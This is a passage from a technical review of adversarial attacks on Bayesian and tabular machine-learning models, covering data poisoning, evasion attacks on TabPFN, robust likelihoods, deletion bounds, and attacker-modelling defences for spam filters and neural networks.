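where $\pi_k$ is the attacker's belief that the victim uses model $M_k$. Arce and colleagues point out that this adds only one step to the gradient estimate, which is to draw a model at random before drawing its parameters. If the attacker can see some of the victim's predictions, Bayes' rule updates the beliefs. Their wine experiments used one substitute at a time, so they don't show how much this would help.

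### The cost of fresh samples

Altering an input leaves the posterior unchanged, so the attacker can draw from the same posterior throughout the search. The point attack by Arce and colleagues uses a fixed number of draws per step. In the distribution attack the number varies, because the method picks a random level $\ell$ and uses $M_0 2^\ell$ draws. If the probability of picking a level is proportional to $2^{-\tau\ell}$, the average number of draws per estimate is

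$$M_0\,\frac{1 - 2^{-\tau}}{1 - 2^{1-\tau}}$$

This is 2.2 times $M_0$ for $\tau = 1.5$ and 8 times $M_0$ for $\tau = 1.1$.

Poisoning takes more computation because every change to the data changes the posterior, so the attacker has to run the sampler again. Carreau and colleagues timed their attacks on a server with 88 processors. On the housing data, the one-step attack took about 6 seconds regardless of how many changes were allowed. The coordinate search, which reruns the sampler for each change, took 32 seconds for 10 changes and 156 seconds for 60. The version of relax-and-round that uses curvature needs only a few rounds of sampling, and took 11 seconds for 10 changes and 27 seconds for 60. Changing 20 records in the microcredit data took 160 seconds.

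These attacks take little compute because the models are small. If one sampling run took an hour, a coordinate search with 60 changes would take about two and a half days.

Starting each Markov chain where the previous one ended reduces computation, but the draws then depend on earlier steps as well as on one another. If the correlation between draws is 0.9 for neighbours and decays geometrically with the distance between them, 1,000 draws estimate a mean about as precisely as 53 independent draws.

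The convergence guarantees assume independent draws, so they don't strictly apply in that case. This matters less to an attacker than to a theorist, because an attacker who knows the model can fit it to the poisoned data and check whether the attack worked before submitting anything. Naveiro and colleagues did much the same in their soil study, using separate sampling runs to measure the results.

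### Learners that infer with a trained network

Some Bayesian learners avoid repeated sampling by training a neural network to do the inference. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) describes the usual method. The analyst draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from each draw, and trains a network to map the data to a distribution over the parameters. This is called amortised inference. The network uses the same weights for every dataset, so most of the computation happens before any real data arrive. According to *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), each new dataset then takes substantially less computation than sampling would.

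This saving also helps the attacker. The posterior is now an explicit function of the data, so an attacker who has the network can use ordinary backpropagation to compute how the posterior responds to a changed value. If the learner uses MCMC, the attacker could train such a network as a fast substitute.

An amortised learner inherits the weaknesses of the posterior it approximates. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) estimated the mean of a normal distribution and found that the learner and the posterior matched on two standard measures of sensitivity to bad data. A network can also have weaknesses of its own, particularly on data unlike its training simulations, and a one-parameter model is a poor test for them. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) describes earlier work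 that made such networks more resistant to attacks by giving up some accuracy in the posterior.

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN apply the same idea to prediction. TabPFN's developers trained it on huge numbers of synthetic tables, which are in effect draws from a prior over datasets. The posterior predictive distribution under that prior has the lowest expected log loss, so a network that minimises its average log loss on such tables approaches that distribution. The network's weights contain the prior, the likelihood and the inference method. When the developer publishes the weights, an attacker lacks only the context, which is the table of labelled records that the user gives the network as input.

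In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked TabPFNv2 and a similar model, TabICL, on credit applications, phishing links and intensive-care records. They altered only the inputs to be classified, kept them within each field's rules, and combined a gradient attack with a genetic search. They attacked only positive cases, and the table gives the percentage of these that each model classified correctly before and after the attack. STG is a neural network for tabular data.

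| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost and much more vulnerable than STG. Access to gradients did not always help the attacker. On phishing links, the gradient attack alone left TabICL at 82.9%, and the genetic search caused most of the drop.

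Keeping the context secret gave limited protection. Djilani and colleagues designed attacks using a tenth of the victim's context, or other records from the same source. On the intensive-care data, these attacks worked almost as well as those designed with the exact context. On the credit data, attacks designed with a large sample of other records worked better than those designed with the exact context. The exact context gave a clear advantage only on phishing links.

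Attacks designed on other types of model transferred unevenly to TabPFNv2. Attacks designed on VIME, another neural network for tables, cut TabPFNv2's figure to 9.9% on credit applications, about as low as a direct attack did, but left it at 90.0% on phishing links.

The defender can also change the context. Djilani and colleagues replaced context records with altered versions, without changing the weights, and raised a foundation model's accuracy under attack on the credit data from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. An STG network trained on altered inputs reached 81.5%.

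An attacker who can write to the context can poison it, and in a simple enough network one record is sufficient. Djilani and colleagues cite work on single-layer linear transformers, which make predictions as if they had taken a step of gradient descent on the context. Starting from zero, one such step on a linear regression predicts

$$\hat y(x) = \eta \sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top x$$

An attacker who can freely set one record's values can use that record's term to make the sum equal any number. The attacks on these simple networks did not readily transfer to larger transformers, but gradient attacks could still compromise them.

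Evidence on poisoned contexts in TabPFN itself is more reassuring, at least for simple attacks. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. The most damaging of its poisoning tests lowered TabPFN's average score from 0.854 to 0.828, and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.782. In another test, poisoning the data near the class boundary lowered each model's score by about 0.01. An attacker might do considerably more damage by using TabPFN's gradients to choose the poison, the approach that *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* examines.

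## Do robust likelihoods limit the damage from corrupted data?

Many of the poisoned Bayesian models assume normally distributed noise, which makes the attacker's job easier. If the noise has variance 1, the log-likelihood of a measurement $x$ has slope $x - \mu$ with respect to the unknown mean $\mu$. This slope determines how strongly the measurement pulls on the posterior. It grows without bound as $x$ moves away from $\mu$, so an attacker who can enter any value can move the posterior as far as they want.

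A heavy-tailed likelihood gives extreme values more probability, so a single one is weaker evidence that the mean has to move. The usual choice is Student's t distribution. With four degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, the pull of a record is

$$\frac{5(x-\mu)}{4+(x-\mu)^2}$$

The pull peaks at 1.25 when the record is 2 away from $\mu$, then falls towards zero. It is 0.48 for a record 10 away and 0.05 for one 100 away.

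### Replacing the log-likelihood

Another approach keeps the normal model but changes how the learner scores its fit. *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference* (2023) explains why this can help. An ordinary posterior concentrates on the parameters with the smallest KL divergence from the process that produced the data. KL divergence depends heavily on improbable values, so analysts can expect stable results only if they are sure about the tails of the model and the data.

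The density power divergence, also called the β-divergence, depends less on the tails. Basu and colleagues introduced it for classical estimation in 1998, and Ghosh and Basu built a posterior on it in 2016. In the form that *Robust Empirical Bayes Small Area Estimation with Density Power Divergence* (2017) gives for records with different distributions, each log-likelihood is replaced by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)^\beta - \frac{1}{1+\beta}\int \pi(t \mid x_i, \theta)^{1+\beta}\,dt$$

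As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary log-likelihood plus a constant. For larger $\beta$, it multiplies each record's influence by the record's probability density raised to the power $\beta$. With normal noise and $\beta = 0.5$, a record 3 standard deviations from the mean gets about a tenth of the weight of a record at the mean. The integral stops the learner from improving its score by making the noise estimate very small.

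The table shows how the likelihoods differ in the example with ten measurements of 1.5 and ten of −0.5. It gives the most probable value of the mean after an attacker changes or deletes one of the −0.5 measurements.

| What happens to the record | Normal | Student's t | Divergence, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It becomes 2.7 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| It becomes 10 | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
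| It becomes 1,000 | 50.50 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| It is deleted | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Both robust methods treat an extreme value almost as if the record were missing, but they do slightly worse than the normal likelihood when the attacker enters a moderate value or deletes the record.

They also widen the posterior on clean data. Its standard deviation is 0.22 with the normal likelihood, 0.29 with Student's t and 0.45 with the divergence. When the data are normal, the divergence-based estimate of a mean needs about 19% more records to match the precision of the normal-likelihood estimate at $\beta = 0.5$, and about 1% more at $\beta = 0.1$. The rest of the extra width comes from the scale of the new score, which depends on the units. With $\beta = 0.5$, switching from metres to centimetres makes the posterior about three times as wide unless the analyst rescales the score.

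Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch adapted Gaussian processes in a similar way in *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression* (2023). Their method gives surprising records a higher noise variance. With their recommended weights, an outcome $y$ whose prior mean is $m$ counts as if its noise variance were

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{(y-m)^2}{c^2}\right)$$

and the method also makes a small correction to the outcome itself. The analyst chooses $c$, which sets how far an outcome can be from $m$ before it loses much weight. With $\sigma = 1$ and $c = 2$, an outcome 10 away from the prior mean has a noise variance of 26.

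This weighting limits how much any one outcome can change the posterior. The posterior keeps its closed form, so the method takes about as much computation as an ordinary Gaussian process. However, the weights depend on the prior mean, not on the fitted curve. If the prior mean is poor, the method discounts real peaks in clean data. False outcomes that an attacker enters close to the prior mean keep almost their full weight.

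### Treating the data as approximate

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, keep the likelihood but drop the assumption that the recorded data are exactly right. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the true data being close to the recorded data, as measured by KL divergence. The allowed distance is itself uncertain, with an exponential distribution of mean $1/\alpha$. The result is approximately a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power below one:

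$$\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n \pi(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{1}{1 + n/\alpha}$$

The learner behaves as if it had $n\zeta$ records, which is never more than $\alpha$. The method works with conjugate priors and with most MCMC samplers, which often run better because tempering flattens the posterior.

Miller and Dunson illustrate the coarsened posterior with a test of whether a coin is fair. To tolerate errors that shift the share of heads by about 0.02, they set $\alpha = 1{,}250$. Suppose an attacker changes 1,000 tails to heads in 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, raising the share of heads from 0.50 to 0.51. If the learner began with a probability of one half that the coin was fair, the ordinary posterior probability is now about one in two million, while the coarsened one is 0.96. The protection fails when the attack goes well beyond the tolerance. If the attacker changes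 6,000 tosses, the coarsened probability falls to 0.004.

Tempering doesn't stop an outlier from moving an estimate. It reduces the weight of every record equally, so under a weak prior it widens the posterior without changing its mean. In the example with twenty measurements, setting $\alpha = 20$ raises the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.32, but changing one measurement from −0.5 to 10 still moves the mean to 1.02, so a decision that depends only on the posterior mean is no safer.

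Conclusions about significance do become harder to reverse, especially in large samples. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the mean of 10,000 normally distributed measurements by six posterior standard deviations by deleting the highest values. This takes about 250 deletions against an ordinary posterior and 900 against one with $\alpha = 1{,}250$. With a million measurements, it takes about 1,900 and 85,000 respectively.

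The extra width also hides real effects. Miller and Dunson simulated a regression in which the true relationship was slightly curved. With 10,000 records, the ordinary 95% intervals for three of the six coefficients were far from the true values, while all six coarsened intervals contained them. But setting $\alpha = 50$ made the 10,000 records count as about 50, and one coarsened interval was much wider than it needed to be. Miller and Dunson chose $\alpha$ using their knowledge of the true curve, whereas a defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget has to guess it.

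*Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) measures closeness by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This suits an attacker's budget better, because changing or deleting 1% of the records moves the distribution of the data by at most 0.01, however extreme the values are. The method reweights the records to fit the model as well as possible within an allowed distance, which in large samples approximately maximises the coarsened likelihood. It produces a point estimate, not a posterior. After a deletion attack, the original dataset is within the allowed distance, but the weights that fit the model best may not be the ones that undo the attack.

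### A limit on what deletion can do

A simple calculation limits the effect of deletions whatever the attacker's strategy. Suppose that each record's log-likelihood $s_i(\theta)$ varies by at most $R$ across all possible parameter vectors. Deleting $B$ records divides the product of prior and likelihood by

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i\ \text{deleted}} s_i(\theta)\Big)$$

The sum in the exponent lies between some number $a$ and $a + BR$, whatever the value of $\theta$. The normalising constant is the integral of the same product, so the deletion also divides it by a number between $e^a$ and $e^{a+BR}$. The ratio of the new posterior density to the old one therefore satisfies

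$$e^{-BR} \le \frac{\pi(\theta \mid D')}{\pi(\theta \mid D)} \le e^{BR}$$

where $D'$ is the data after the deletions. With $R = 0.1$ and $B = 7$, the density at any point changes by at most a factor of 2.01. The odds of any statement about the parameters obey the same limit, so odds of 49 to 1 can fall to 24 to 1 at worst. Adding a copy of a record counts as much as a deletion, and changing a record's value counts as two changes.

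A normal likelihood has no finite $R$, because the log-likelihood of any measurement falls without limit as $\mu$ moves away from that measurement. The same is true of Student's t, although its log-likelihood falls much more slowly. The divergence-based score is bounded. For normal noise with a known variance of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, it varies by at most 1.26, but seven deletions could still change the density by a factor of about 7,000.

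An analyst could bring $R$ down to 0.1 by multiplying the score by 0.08, but the posterior from 10,000 normal measurements would then be about as wide as an ordinary posterior from 270. Even this might not protect a close decision. In the radon survey, the expected health cost was 2,188 and the remedial work cost 2,000. With $R$ at 0.1, the limit on the change from seven deletions would be a factor of 2.01, which would allow the expected health cost to fall to 1,087. $R$ would have to be below 0.013 to guarantee that this cost stayed above 2,000 after seven deletions.

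### The link to privacy

Differential privacy provides a similar guarantee for a different reason. It requires that changing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor, so that the result reveals little about that person. This also limits how much an attacker can gain by corrupting one record.

Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling*, proved that some ordinary posteriors already meet this requirement. They assume that replacing a dataset $x$ with another dataset $y$ changes the log-likelihood by at most $L$ times the distance $\rho(x, y)$ between them, for every parameter value. The posterior probability of any set $A$ of parameter values then satisfies

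$$P(A \mid x) \le e^{2L\rho(x,y)}\,P(A \mid y)$$

One factor of $e^{L\rho}$ comes from the likelihood and the other from the normalising constant. $L$, unlike $R$, limits the effect of changing the data while the parameters stay fixed.

For a word's frequency in spam, $L$ is infinite if the learner allows a frequency of exactly zero, because that value makes even one occurrence of the word impossible. If the learner allows only the values 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95, $L$ is about 3, and under the bound one changed message can alter a probability by at most a factor of 400. Dimitrakakis and colleagues also prove a weaker result for priors that put little probability on the most sensitive parameter values.

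Bounded scores also help protect privacy. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference through β-Divergence One Posterior Sampling* (2023) proposes releasing one draw from a posterior based on the β-divergence. This extends differential privacy through posterior sampling to models such as linear regression, where the ordinary log-likelihood is unbounded.

### Can a tiny change to the model produce any conclusion?

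All these methods assume that the model is roughly right. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) proves that even a model extremely close to the original can give a completely different posterior. One theorem considers models within any small total variation distance of the original. If the data are precise enough, some of these models give the highest posterior estimate that the original model class allows and others give the lowest, however many records there are. In the second theorem, the analyst specifies only finitely many features of the prior, such as the distribution of the first hundred moments. Under weak conditions, the priors that fit this description also produce the whole range of posterior estimates.

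In their example, an analyst observes a single value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. A second model is the same, except that every distribution whose mean is not very close to 1 has a narrow notch in its density around 0.5. The notch makes the observed value a billion times less probable under these distributions, but it is so narrow that each distribution barely changes. Only the distributions without a notch can now explain the observation, so the posterior estimate jumps to nearly 1.

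Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the proofs but deny that they undermine Bayesian inference. They argue that nobody could place the notches before seeing the data or would believe such a model afterwards. In their example, four measurements between 0.15 and 0.40 give a posterior mean of 0.26. Notches can push the mean close to 1, but only by favouring distributions under which four values that low have a probability of about $10^{-38}$.

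Owhadi and colleagues reply that a sensitivity analysis always looks for the worst prior given the data, so this objection would rule out the standard way of checking Bayesian robustness. Wasserman still considered the challenge unanswered in *Wasserman on Wasserman* (December 2013). In *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, Evans criticised a companion paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), on other grounds. Evans argued that real measurements have finite precision, so a paradox that disappears when everything is finite comes from the mathematics, and that the class of priors may be too large. According to the companion paper, the brittleness doesn't seem to result mainly from Bayesian methods.

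For data poisoning, Wallstrom and Higdon's reply is persuasive. The theorems are about changing the model while the data stay fixed, but a poisoner changes the data and usually has no access to the model. Even an attacker who could change the likelihood would have easier options than cutting notches in it.

The theorems are more useful for what they imply about defences. They imply that a learner that no data can move far is safe from poisoning but also learns little from honest data. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, a blog update with the same title as the paper, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) agree that dividing the data into coarse enough categories restores robustness, but say that the learner then gives up some ability to converge on the truth. The original paper gives a numerical example of the same trade-off. If every model must give the observed data a probability within a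 factor of 2 of some reference value, the worst-case estimate of a probability rises from 0.5 before the data to 0.8 after them. With a factor of 10, it rises to 0.99. The data can multiply the odds by at most $2^2$ or $10^2$, which is the same arithmetic as in the deletion bound.

### Attacks that leave no outliers

Robust likelihoods discount values that look wrong, but deletion leaves only genuine values. In the twenty-measurement example, an attacker who wants a mean near zero has to delete seven of the high measurements if the learner uses a normal likelihood, but only five if it uses Student's t or the divergence-based posterior. The example exaggerates the difference because its measurements form two separate clusters, and the robust methods move quickly towards the larger one.

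Heavy-tailed likelihoods do help when a conclusion depends on a few extreme records, because they give those records less influence, so deleting them changes little. The single deletion that reversed the estimated effect of microcredit probably removed such a record. But even in the model designed for extreme profits, deleting a few records was enough to make the main result inconclusive.

Optimised attacks don't rely only on outliers. When Naveiro and colleagues attacked the soil survey, they deleted sites spread along the river, on both frequently and rarely flooded ground. All three of their case studies used normal likelihoods, so they don't show how a robust posterior would have fared. Naveiro and colleagues describe extending existing Bayesian defences from evasion to poisoning as a natural next step, and Carreau and colleagues had also called for research on robust defences.

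Two robust posteriors from 2025 address altered inputs instead. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* replaces the likelihood with its worst case over small changes to the inputs and derives guarantees for performance on new data. This worst case has a closed form for linear models with normal and other exponential-family outcomes. Arce and colleagues trained on simulated attacks and found that the resulting posterior also resisted kinds of attack not used in training. Neither method certifies a posterior against deleted or falsified training records. The privacy theorem does, but its certificate is very weak for the word-frequency learner.

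## Does it help a Bayesian learner to model the attacker?

Robust likelihoods protect against many kinds of bad data without requiring assumptions about who produced it. A defender who has some idea of what the attacker wants can try to predict the attack instead. Researchers first did this with game theory, and Bayesian statisticians later replaced the game with a probability model of the attacker.

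### Spam filtering as a game

In the 2004 game by Dalvi and colleagues, the filter's designer gains from correct decisions, and the spammer gains from messages that get through, minus the cost of altering them. Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Finding one is generally intractable here, because the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. Dalvi and colleagues used three moves instead:

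1. The designer trains a naive Bayes filter as if nobody had altered any messages.
2. For each blocked message, the spammer finds the cheapest changes that get it through, and makes them if they cost less than the gain.
3. The designer works out which originals the spammer would have turned into each received message, and adjusts the filter accordingly.

The third move works only if the designer knows the spammer's costs and gains.

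Later games changed the order of play but kept this assumption. Rios Insua and colleagues describe a leader-follower game from 2011, in which the designer picks the model's parameters and the attacker sees them before altering the data. Adversarial training, which fits a model to the worst permitted alteration of each input, is a game of this type in which the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. Equal gain and loss is a poor description of spam, because a spammer gains nothing when a filter blocks legitimate mail. In games with incomplete information, each side may have private aims, but both sides must still agree on how probable the possible aims are.

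Rios Insua and colleagues object that real attackers hide their aims and methods. Lowd and Meek had already called it unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Dalvi and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that each side can usually make a rough guess about the other. Whether a rough guess is enough depends on how badly the defence performs when the guess is wrong.

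### Putting probabilities on the attacker

Adversarial risk analysis takes the defender's side and treats the attacker's choice as an unknown quantity. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, applied it to spam. The defender

1. puts probability distributions on the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs about the filter,
2. draws one value from each distribution and finds the attack that would suit such an attacker best,
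3. repeats this many times and takes the share of draws that lead to each attack as its probability, and
4. applies Bayes' rule, summing over every original message that could have become the received one.

If the spammer alters only spam, the last step for a received message $x'$ is

$$P(\text{spam} \mid x') \propto P(\text{spam}) \sum_x P(x \mid \text{spam})\,P(x \to x')$$

where $P(x \to x')$ is the probability that the spammer turns $x$ into $x'$. The formula for legitimate mail has no sum, because nobody alters it.

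Consider a set of 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages. Among the spam, 100 messages contain "prize" but not "meeting", and one contains both. Among the legitimate messages, five contain "prize" but not "meeting", and five contain both. A spammer may add "meeting" to a message that has only "prize".

Suppose the spammer gains 5 when a message gets through and loses 5 when the filter blocks it, and that adding a word subtracts 0.5 either way. If the spammer is risk-neutral, adding the word is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a block by more than 0.05. The designer doesn't know how much the spammer expects the word to lower that chance, so draws the expected reduction uniformly between −0.1 and 0.4. Adding the word is then worthwhile in 70% of the draws.

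When a message with both words arrives, the designer counts $100 \times 0.7 + 1 = 71$ spam messages that could have produced it, against five legitimate ones, so the probability of spam is 71/76, or 0.93. The table shows how many errors this designer and two others would make on the 111 messages that contain "prize".

| What the designer assumes | P(spam), "prize" alone | P(spam), both words | Errors if the spammer never adds the word | Errors if the spammer always does |
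|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spammer never adds it | 0.95 | 0.17 | 6 | 106 |
| The spammer adds it with probability 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 10 | 10 |
| The spammer always adds it | 0 | 0.95 | 105 | 5 |

A designer who is certain about the spammer does best if that belief is correct, but very badly otherwise. The uncertain designer never does badly, but blocks all ten legitimate messages. The five errors in the bottom right corner are one fewer than an ordinary filter makes with no attack. A predictable attacker gives the filter extra information, because if every spammer adds "meeting", a message without it must be legitimate.

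The spammer's belief about the filter is the hardest part to model. It depends on what the spammer thinks the designer expects, which depends on what the designer thinks the spammer thinks, and so on. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues stop this regress early by centring the spammer's belief on the filter's probability that the altered message is spam and letting the designer choose how much that belief varies.

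### Tests on spam filters

Rios Insua and colleagues ran their main experiment on 4,601 emails, each reduced to the presence or absence of 54 words. The spammer could add one word per message, which lowered the accuracy of an ordinary naive Bayes filter from 88.6% to 76.1%. A filter that modeled the attacker was 91.9% accurate under attack. It missed 17.7% of spam, compared with 50% for the ordinary filter, and wrongly blocked 1.9% of legitimate mail. The paper's false alarm rate for the ordinary filter is printed as 68%, but only about 6.8% fits that filter's accuracy under attack.

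The defended filter beat the ordinary one even on clean mail, for the same reason as in the small example. Altering a message is so easy for spammers that unaltered spam is rare, which makes the defended filter less likely to flag a legitimate email that resembles unaltered spam.

This test favoured the designer's filter, because the simulated spammer's gains and costs equalled the averages of the designer's distributions. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues also tried spammers whose beliefs about the filter differed from the expected ones. When the difference was small, a game-theoretic filter did about as well as theirs, and a designer who allowed for too much uncertainty did worse. When the difference was large, their filter did better than the game-theoretic one. Their filter's accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. These tests changed only the spammer's beliefs, so they don't show what happens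 if the spammer uses a kind of attack the designer never considered, such as misspelling words.

The method also worked when the spammer could add two words. The table gives results on attacked mail for a faster version that samples half of the possible originals.

| Emails | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended | Spam missed, undefended | Spam missed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original collection | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% |
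| Enron | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

Sampling is necessary because the number of possible originals grows quickly. With 54 words and no limit on the changes, any received message could have come from $2^{54}$ originals, about 18 million billion, and each requires its own simulation of the attacker. In the one-word experiment, sampling half of the originals typically halved the running time and lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5%. Sampling a tenth lowered accuracy to 84.1%.

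### Beyond naive Bayes

In all these experiments, the defender uses a Bayesian model of the attacker, but the filter is a classical naive Bayes model. The method also needs $P(x \mid \text{spam})$, the probability of a whole message, which logistic regression and most neural networks don't provide. Those models need protection too. When Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego (2020), in *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification*, let an attacker change up to two words per message, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 92.8% to 68.1%. The accuracy of a random forest, the best of the four models on clean mail, fell from 94.6% to 66.3%.

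*Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to such models by sampling possible original messages with approximate Bayesian computation. In its basic form, this method draws a clean message, simulates the attack on it and keeps the clean message if the result is close to the message received. The classifier then averages its predictions over the messages it kept. The defender only has to simulate attacks, not calculate their probabilities. But close matches become rare as the number of features grows, so the paper also develops a version for large problems that accounts for attacks during training.

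*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) tests the training version on spam, using logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers. The classifiers are approximately Bayesian because each prediction averages over five posterior draws. Both recovered the accuracy they had lost to the attack and exceeded what the original classifiers achieved on clean mail.

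### The attacker as a random channel

Arce and colleagues, who had earlier shown that attackers can manipulate Bayesian predictions, proposed a unified framework for defence in October 2025. It covers both regression and classification, and represents the attacker by a random channel $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$, the probability that a clean input $x$ arrives as $x'$. The channel may depend on the model's parameters $\theta$ because the attacker may know them. It can be simple noise, a standard attack with noise added, a mixture of attacks, or a second neural network that learns to attack.

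The reactive defence leaves training alone and tries to infer the clean input when a prediction is needed. In its simplest form, it treats every training input $x_i$ as a candidate:

$$w_{im} \propto p(x' \mid x_i, \theta_m), \qquad \pi(y \mid x', D) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{i} w_{im}\,\pi(y \mid x_i, \theta_m)$$

The $\theta_m$ are $M$ draws from the posterior, and the weights for each draw add up to 1. A candidate gets a high weight if the channel would probably have turned it into $x'$. A second version also gives more weight to the draws that best explain the received input.

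The proactive defence changes the training. It replaces each record's likelihood with its average over the attacks that the channel might make, which gives a robust posterior proportional to

$$\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n E_{x_i' \sim p(\cdot \mid x_i, \theta)}\big[\pi(y_i \mid x_i', \theta)\big]$$

The robust posterior gives high probability only to parameters that still predict the right label after an attack. Arce and colleagues approximate it by variational inference. Prediction then takes no longer than usual, because the learner averages over the robust posterior as it would over any other.

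They prove that the two defences generally give different predictions. For example, in a simple regression, suppose clean inputs $x$ have mean 0 and variance 1, the outcome is $2x$ plus noise of variance 1, and the learner has plenty of data. The channel adds normal noise of variance 1 to the input, and the learner then receives an input of 2.

- An ordinary learner predicts a mean of 4 with variance 1.
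- The reactive defence infers that the clean input was probably nearer 1, and predicts a mean of 2 with variance 3.
- The proactive defence learns a slope of about 1.34 instead of 2, and predicts a mean of 2.69 with variance 1.

If the channel is right, the reactive prediction is also right, including its higher variance. If nobody altered the input, the correct mean is 4 and the reactive defence has the largest error.

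### Two older defences as special cases

Adversarial training is the proactive defence without any uncertainty. Suppose the channel always makes the single worst change within the budget $\varepsilon$, the prior is flat, and the learner keeps only the most probable parameter vector. The robust posterior then reduces to

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|z - x_i\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(y_i, f_\theta(z)\big)$$

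Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. It corresponds to the reactive defence when the channel adds normal noise, the learner uses a single parameter vector, and the prior treats all clean inputs as equally plausible. The clean input is then equally likely to lie in any direction from the received input $x'$, so the defence averages predictions over noisy copies of $x'$. Standard randomised smoothing counts votes instead of averaging probabilities.

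In the regression example, this flat prior would leave the predicted mean at 4. The reactive defence moved the mean to 2 only because it used the fact that inputs near 0 are more common.

### How well the defences worked

Arce and colleagues tested the defences on Bayesian neural networks fitted by variational inference. The table gives results for MNIST digits against an attacker who could move each image by a distance of 2 using 50 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Log loss is the average negative log probability of the correct digit.

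| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD | Log loss, no attack | Log loss, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Proactive, one-step attack plus noise | 96% | 67% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Proactive, mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Proactive, learned attacker | 96% | 60% | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Reactive, equal weights on draws | 87% | 77% | 10.18 | 10.71 |
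| Reactive, reweighted draws | 89% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |

The proactive networks kept their accuracy on clean images because half of their training images (40% in the mixture) had no attack beyond random noise. When Arce and colleagues trained only against the learned attacker, accuracy on clean images fell to 59%.

The comparison with adversarial training is less impressive because the baseline trained on one-step attacks instead of the usual PGD. The proactive defence in the third row also trained on one-step attacks, but with random noise added, and did far better, so some randomness in the simulated attacker seems to help a great deal.

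The reactive defences were the most accurate under attack, but Arce and colleagues don't specify whether the attacker's gradients accounted for the step that infers the clean input. If the gradients ignored that step, a better attack might do more damage, as happened with many earlier defences that relied on misleading gradients.

None of the defences made the stated probabilities trustworthy under PGD. A model that gave every digit a probability of 0.1 would have a log loss of 2.30, lower than any figure in the last column. The reactive defences had a log loss above 2.30 even on clean images. In principle they should report uncertainty well, as in the regression example, but they used only five posterior draws and 100 candidate images. The proactive mixture and learned-attacker defences did better when the network had to reject its most uncertain inputs, half of which were pictures of clothing.

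Results for regression varied by dataset. On wine quality, an attack on both error and uncertainty raised the undefended network's error from 0.75 to 22.47, but raised the error of the network trained against a learned attacker only from 0.79 to 0.96. On Californian house prices, PGD raised the undefended network's error from 0.20 to 0.43. The network trained on a mixture of attacks did worse, with an error of 0.52 under PGD. The network trained against a learned attacker did slightly better, at 0.41, but its error on clean data was 0.33, so modelling the attacker lost more accuracy on clean data than it gained under attack.

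The proactive defence roughly doubled training time on MNIST, from 2.5 to 4.7 milliseconds per batch. The reactive defence raised the time for one prediction from 1.6 milliseconds to about 2.5 seconds. On the regression data, which have few features, predictions took only about five times as long as usual.

### One probability model for two opponents

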